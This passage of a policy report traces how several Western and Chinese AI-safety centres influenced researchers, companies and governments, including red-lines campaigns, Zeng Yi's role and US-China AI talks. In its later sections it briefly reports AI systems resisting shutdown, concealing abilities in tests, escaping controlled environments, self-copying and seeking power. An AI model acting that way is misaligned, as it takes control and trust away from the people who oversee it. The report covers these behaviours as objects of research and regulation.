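The widest joint action was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026. CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, was one of the organisers. The *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* lists Zeng and Russell as prominent signatories and Beijing-AISI as a signatory organisation. The call's *Individual Signatories* also lists Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price and Jaan Tallinn, another CSER founder.

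People connected with all five centres therefore supported the same text without having to agree on any particular red line. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but leave scientists and diplomats to choose and define the red lines in later talks. This made the call easier to sign than the Beijing statement, but it also postponed the hardest disagreements, including what would count as mass surveillance.

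### Visas, security rules and export controls

Some obstacles to cooperation are practical. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that many Chinese researchers read English but few Western researchers read Chinese, so Western researchers know less of Chinese work than Chinese researchers know of theirs. They also cite visa restrictions. Participants in the July 2019 workshop reported that organisers had excluded Chinese people from some meetings about Chinese AI.

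The pandemic began a few months after the China-UK centre launched. China kept its borders largely closed from March 2020 until January 2023, which probably helps explain why the partners produced online recordings but did not exchange researchers.

Security rules have since become stricter. Since 2021 Britain has required many foreign researchers, including Chinese ones, to obtain clearance before working on certain sensitive technologies at its universities. A workshop on ethics would rarely need this, but joint work on the design of AI systems might. In March 2025 the United States placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its list of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled technology without a licence. The Academy had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue a year earlier, and Zeng had named it among his affiliations on the 2020 paper.

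These rules do not forbid scientists to meet or publish together. It is unclear whether the rules stopped any of these centres' projects, but they make some kinds of work much harder than others. Researchers can still write a joint statement, but testing a powerful model together may require them to share chips, software or confidential details of how the model works. Nearly everything the centres have done together has been discussion, writing or signing, which requires no such sharing.

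### Contacts in late 2026

Contacts between individual scientists have outlasted the China-UK centre's visible activity. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh launched a research network in 2025, the same year as their report for the World Internet Conference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence by a large international group, lists both Zeng and Russell as authors. Russell also served with two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, on the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026. The exchange led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

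Agreement between governments has been harder to reach. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the head of the American delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026). The United States did sign the summit's main statement, after refusing to sign one a year earlier. But its position contradicts the plan for a UN-centred system and makes the red-lines campaign's deadline, less than three months away, look unrealistic.

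The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments prioritised building countries' capacity to develop and use AI.

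## Influence on researchers, companies and governments

Citation counts, a common measure of scholarly influence, would give a misleading ranking of these centres. Bostrom's article on existential risk came out in 2013 and the Beijing paper on super co-alignment in 2025, so researchers have had about thirteen years to cite the first and little more than one to cite the second. Dividing each total by the paper's age would help, but it would not account for differences between fields. Machine learning researchers, CHAI's main readers, publish many papers quickly, and a successful paper in their field can collect more citations in a year than a respected philosophy article does in ten. The large English-language indexes also cover Chinese journals patchily, so they miss some citations of the Beijing centres' work in China.

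A high citation count can even come from a misreading. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in an Oxford programme connected with FHI, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs may be at risk from automation, meaning that computers could in principle take them over. Many people repeated the figure as a forecast of unemployment, and Sandberg calls the claim widely cited and misunderstood. Counting those citations would make FHI look influential on a subject far removed from human extinction.

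The number of papers a centre publishes is no better a measure of its influence. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that its researchers may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants.

### Who borrows from whom

The Beijing researchers take many of their starting points from the West, though they disagree with much of what they borrow. Zeng and his colleagues use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, his comparison with gorillas and a revised version of his grid of risks. They discuss Russell's assistance games only to argue that one-way learning from people is not enough.

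Other Chinese scientists have ideas that resemble Western ones. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in an online newsletter, describes a 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote with six others. The paper divides the dangers of very general AI into models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness", which roughly matches an earlier Western classification. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed machines that keep revising their understanding of human values. This reminds Logogram of Russell's ideas and of a method that companies already use, in which a model uses a written list of values. Zhou could have got the idea from either source or from neither.

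Ideas are harder to trace from Beijing to the West than in the other direction. Friederich used "symbiosis" in the title of his article on AI and liberal democracies, but the word alone is weak evidence of Zeng's influence, because the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960. Better evidence would be a Western paper that cited Zeng for a more distinctive idea, such as a machine's claim to continued existence or the joint revision of values by people and machines.

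Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and one of the founders of AI research in China, also disagrees with Zeng's view that a safe machine needs a sense of self. He has speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness, but he thinks this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence.

Beijing's researchers borrow concepts from Oxford and Berkeley. MIRI makes the clearest Western use of Zeng's own words, quoting him as evidence that people in China are worried about AI.

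### Alumni and offshoots

In November 2006 FHI helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, from which the forum LessWrong later grew. Many people who now work on AI safety first met the subject on LessWrong. FHI also supplied CSER's first executive director and the whole governance team that became an independent centre in 2021.

FHI's conferences brought in people already established in AI. Demis Hassabis spoke at the January 2011 meeting, when his company DeepMind was new. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at FHI's September 2013 conference, three years before he founded CHAI. Sandberg gives much of the credit for the conferences' success to Vincent Müller, who is now a collaborating fellow of the ethics centre in Beijing. FHI's members also began to publish at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

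By 2018 FHI had money to hire but often found applicants' interests too narrow. It therefore started a two-year programme for young researchers, and scholarships for doctoral students in subjects ranging from law to zoology.

Several people from FHI and CHAI went on to jobs at the companies that build the most advanced systems:

- **Allan Dafoe**, who set up FHI's governance team, moved to Google DeepMind.
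- **Jan Leike**, who took part in FHI's safety discussions, later co-led a safety team at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.
- **Anca Dragan**, a co-author of CHAI's first paper on assistance games, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.
- **Rohin Shah**, who did his doctorate at CHAI, also went to Google DeepMind.

Some of CHAI's doctoral students stayed outside the companies. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which helped to organise the first of the dialogues where Russell and Zeng signed joint statements.

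These careers show that companies wanted people with this training, but they are weaker evidence that the centres changed what companies do. People who applied to FHI or CHAI were already worried about AI and might have found safety jobs without the centres. Companies also hired the centres' researchers without always adopting their ideas. They have trained most chatbots with human feedback, not with CHAI's assistance games. That method developed from an important 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which Leike co-wrote, but he was working at DeepMind by then, so FHI deserves at most a small share of the credit.

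Influence on companies may also have been harmful. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he feared what others might do with AI. If the book contributed to that decision, FHI's warning helped to start one of the main competitors in a race that many of the institute's researchers thought dangerous. Nobody can say how AI would have developed otherwise, since DeepMind already existed and other companies had commercial reasons to invest.

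In Beijing, the people around Zeng have mostly joined other organisations he leads, such as Beijing-AISI. This may help the group reach city officials, but it spreads their ideas less widely than working for different employers would. The careers of the ethics centre's student fellows would be a better test of the centre's influence, because a graduate who joined DeepSeek or Alibaba could bring its methods to a company that builds large models.

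### What governments took from the Western centres

FHI has the longest list of documented contacts with governments. At least eight of its staff spoke to the British Parliament, Bostrom addressed a meeting at the United Nations in October 2015, and several junior researchers worked in government for a time. During the pandemic FHI's researchers set up a forecasting project that gave officials in several countries tailored analysis. There is more to learn from cases where a document or a speech carries some trace of the institute:

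| Year | Document or speech | FHI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser | Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote a section on existential risk from new technologies |
| 2017 | *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* | FHI joined the workshop behind it, which Finland's foreign ministry co-organised |
| 2020 | The UN's Human Development Report | Ord contributed |
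| 2021 | *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks | FHI's researchers co-wrote it, and the Paymaster General, a British minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech |
| 2021 | The British prime minister's speech to the UN General Assembly | The speech quoted Ord's *The Precipice* |

Most of this evidence of influence comes from Sandberg, who had reason to include every success. It shows that officials had heard of existential risk and were willing to use the researchers' work, but it doesn't include any laws or budgets.

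Boris Johnson's speech also shows that a politician can borrow a researcher's phrase without adopting his argument. Johnson was speaking mainly about climate change when he used Ord's picture of humanity as a reckless adolescent. In his book, Ord estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years is about one in a thousand. He puts the chance from misaligned AI at about one in ten, a hundred times as high.

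*Future Proof* had eleven authors, including Haydn Belfield of CSER and Jess Whittlestone, who had written the 2020 paper on cooperation between cultures with Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. CSER can claim part of the credit because of Belfield's role, but the eleven came from several organisations, so it is impossible to say which of them persuaded the minister.

CHAI's access to government has depended heavily on Russell's reputation. In July 2023, for example, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee when senators were considering how to regulate AI. The invitation gave him a chance to persuade lawmakers, but it is weak evidence that he succeeded.

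### Zeng on international bodies

Zeng's best-documented influence on policy outside China has been through committees. He was one of 24 experts whom UNESCO appointed to draft its recommendation on the ethics of AI. The member states adopted the text, including its ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, in 2021. According to Singer and colleagues, he also served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

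The advisory body had about forty members, including CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its final report, in September 2024, it recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The advice led to new institutions more clearly here than in any of FHI's cases, and a Beijing centre and a Cambridge centre both had a small part in it. But no single member of such a large body deserves much of the credit, and governments negotiated over the recommendations for a year before acting on them.

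The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng sat on the expert advisory panel for the 2025 edition. Governments and international organisations nominated the panel's members, who commented on drafts. The separate team that wrote the text included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation with no formal connection to Zeng's centres. She may therefore have influenced the wording more than he did, although his position was more prominent.

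### The national network and Tsinghua University

Zeng is less central at home than his international posts might suggest. Singer and colleagues call Tsinghua University the "nucleus" of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes. The network's telephone number and address are both at Tsinghua. Of the four people whom Singer and colleagues single out as important in building it, only Zeng works elsewhere:

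| Person | Institution | Connection with China's leadership or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | China's only winner of the Turing Award, and recipient of a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | Adviser to the State Council, and chair of the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms |
| Fu Ying | Tsinghua | Former vice minister of foreign affairs, who led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 |
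| Zeng Yi | Institute of Automation | Member of the national AI governance committee |

The 2021 norms are the main national text that Zeng may have contributed to. Singer and colleagues regard the norms, which include a rule on human control, as the first significant sign of concern about very powerful AI in Chinese policy. But Xue chaired the committee, and Fu's principles already included controllability. The rule is also closer to Xue and Fu's position than to Zeng's, since he was writing about a future partnership between people and machines.

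The network's design still allows Zeng some influence. It joins existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one over the others, and Singer and colleagues expect it to matter mainly by raising the political standing of those institutions and their experts. The network does not seem to test models itself, but some of its members do, and so, apparently, does Beijing-AISI, which is outside the network. If officials come to rely on such tests, Zeng's researchers could affect a decision about a particular model without having much say over national strategy.

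Chinese policy has moved in the direction that these scientists wanted. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how concern about catastrophic risks grew first among China's leading technical researchers and then gained some support in policy circles. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise the safety of AI. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so the leaders may have had more ordinary dangers in mind.

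A safety framework issued two months later, in September 2024, was more specific. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. A revised version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence.

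The framework closely resembles the Beijing red lines on self-copying and power seeking. Zeng, Russell and others had signed those red lines six months earlier, and senior Chinese officials had seen them. The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced the framework, but its drafters could have found the same dangers in Bostrom's book, foreign government reports or the work of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Establishing who persuaded whom would require a draft with comments or an account from one of the drafters.

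By 2026 officials also had events to learn from. According to MIRI, the third version of the framework, from September 2026, covers industry reports of AI systems that resisted shutdown, concealed their abilities in tests or broke out of controlled environments. FHI and CHAI had studied resistance to shutdown years before, when it was only a theory. Their work may have helped people recognise the behaviour, but the companies' reports probably alarmed regulators more than another philosophical argument could have.

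### Whose views Zeng represents

MIRI, which wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, has a strong interest in showing that China would cooperate. Its memo on promising signals from China collects statements from "the Chinese government and prominent figures". Zeng appears in four of the 13 entries in the October 2026 version. Other entries quote President Xi, Premier Li Qiang, the foreign ministry and China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI.

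These entries express different fears, and a quick reader could easily attribute Zeng's fear of extinction to Xi. Xi warned in July 2026 of "loss of control", and China's ambassador to the UN said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button". Zeng said that AI could cause human extinction. In a 2024 interview he compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants, and on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 he said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

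The memo also names Zeng among the leaders of the national safety network, citing Singer and colleagues, who describe him only as a notable figure in building it. MIRI has corrected the memo before. The July version dated the network's founding to June 2025, and the October version gives the correct month, February.

There is good evidence that Zeng's view of extinction differs from the government's. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state supervision can control. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, a *China Daily* editorial described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Yet Zeng had argued in the same newspaper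 that year for slowing the development of superintelligence. The government may object less to slowing down than to Americans setting the terms, but its spokesmen have not adopted his recommendation.

MIRI could reply that, even without Zeng's statements, its case would still have the support of Xi's warning and the 2026 safety framework. Official language has also come close to Zeng's at times. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website described loss of control as a threat to human survival. But such a commentary carries less authority than a regulation, and Xi's warning does not commit China to accepting foreign inspectors. The memo is good evidence that China's leaders would discuss the danger, but weaker evidence that they would sign the kind of halt agreement MIRI wants.

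Zeng's public statements may not reflect his own beliefs. Logogram argues that Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party in public and that some may repeat a message officials have given them. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position, and their choice of words then gives some indication of what they think. Logogram doubts that experts' warnings about AI are a performance for foreigners, because most of those it examined were in Chinese, for audiences in China. But it thinks some scientists may talk about AI safety to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", especially if their interest is recent and shallow.

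Logogram was writing about Huang, Zhou and Zhang, but by the same tests Zeng very probably means what he says about extinction. He told a Shanghai newspaper in Chinese that a six-month pause would be too short, so his warnings are not aimed only at foreign audiences. His interest dates from at least 2018, and his laboratory has spent years on the problem, though its solutions are unproven.

His statements on international politics are harder to interpret. At a seminar in Beijing in July 2026, he said that the UN was "uniquely positioned" to provide a central platform for AI safety, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*. The Chinese government says much the same, so the remark is weak evidence of his own views. His warnings of extinction are better evidence because they go further than official policy.

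### The dialogue between the United States and China

None of the five centres has a documented role in the official AI talks between China and the United States. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue. The first round took place that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Their posts suggest that both governments see AI largely as an economic and strategic matter, and neither man has any obvious connection with Zeng, Russell or CSER.

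The centres may have affected the talks indirectly by making certain ideas familiar, but even that is hard to show. Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the meeting included this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Zeng had told the Security Council in 2023 that humans must make the final decision on nuclear weapons, and Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons for longer. But America, Britain and France had committed to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, so Zeng was supporting an idea that powerful governments had already accepted. Xi joined them in November 2024.

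Safety researchers could still gain a practical role. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, such as an agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Somebody with technical training would have to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would do it. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials were still discussing who would attend the next round of talks, planned for 27 November.

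If China did turn to its safety institutions, the national network would be the natural choice, because its main job is already to represent China to foreign counterparts. That would favour Tsinghua, though the Institute of Automation could take part as a member. Beijing-AISI might contribute tests of Chinese models. In the United States, the work would more likely go to a government body than to a university centre such as CHAI, because the reports could contain military secrets or confidential details of a company's systems.
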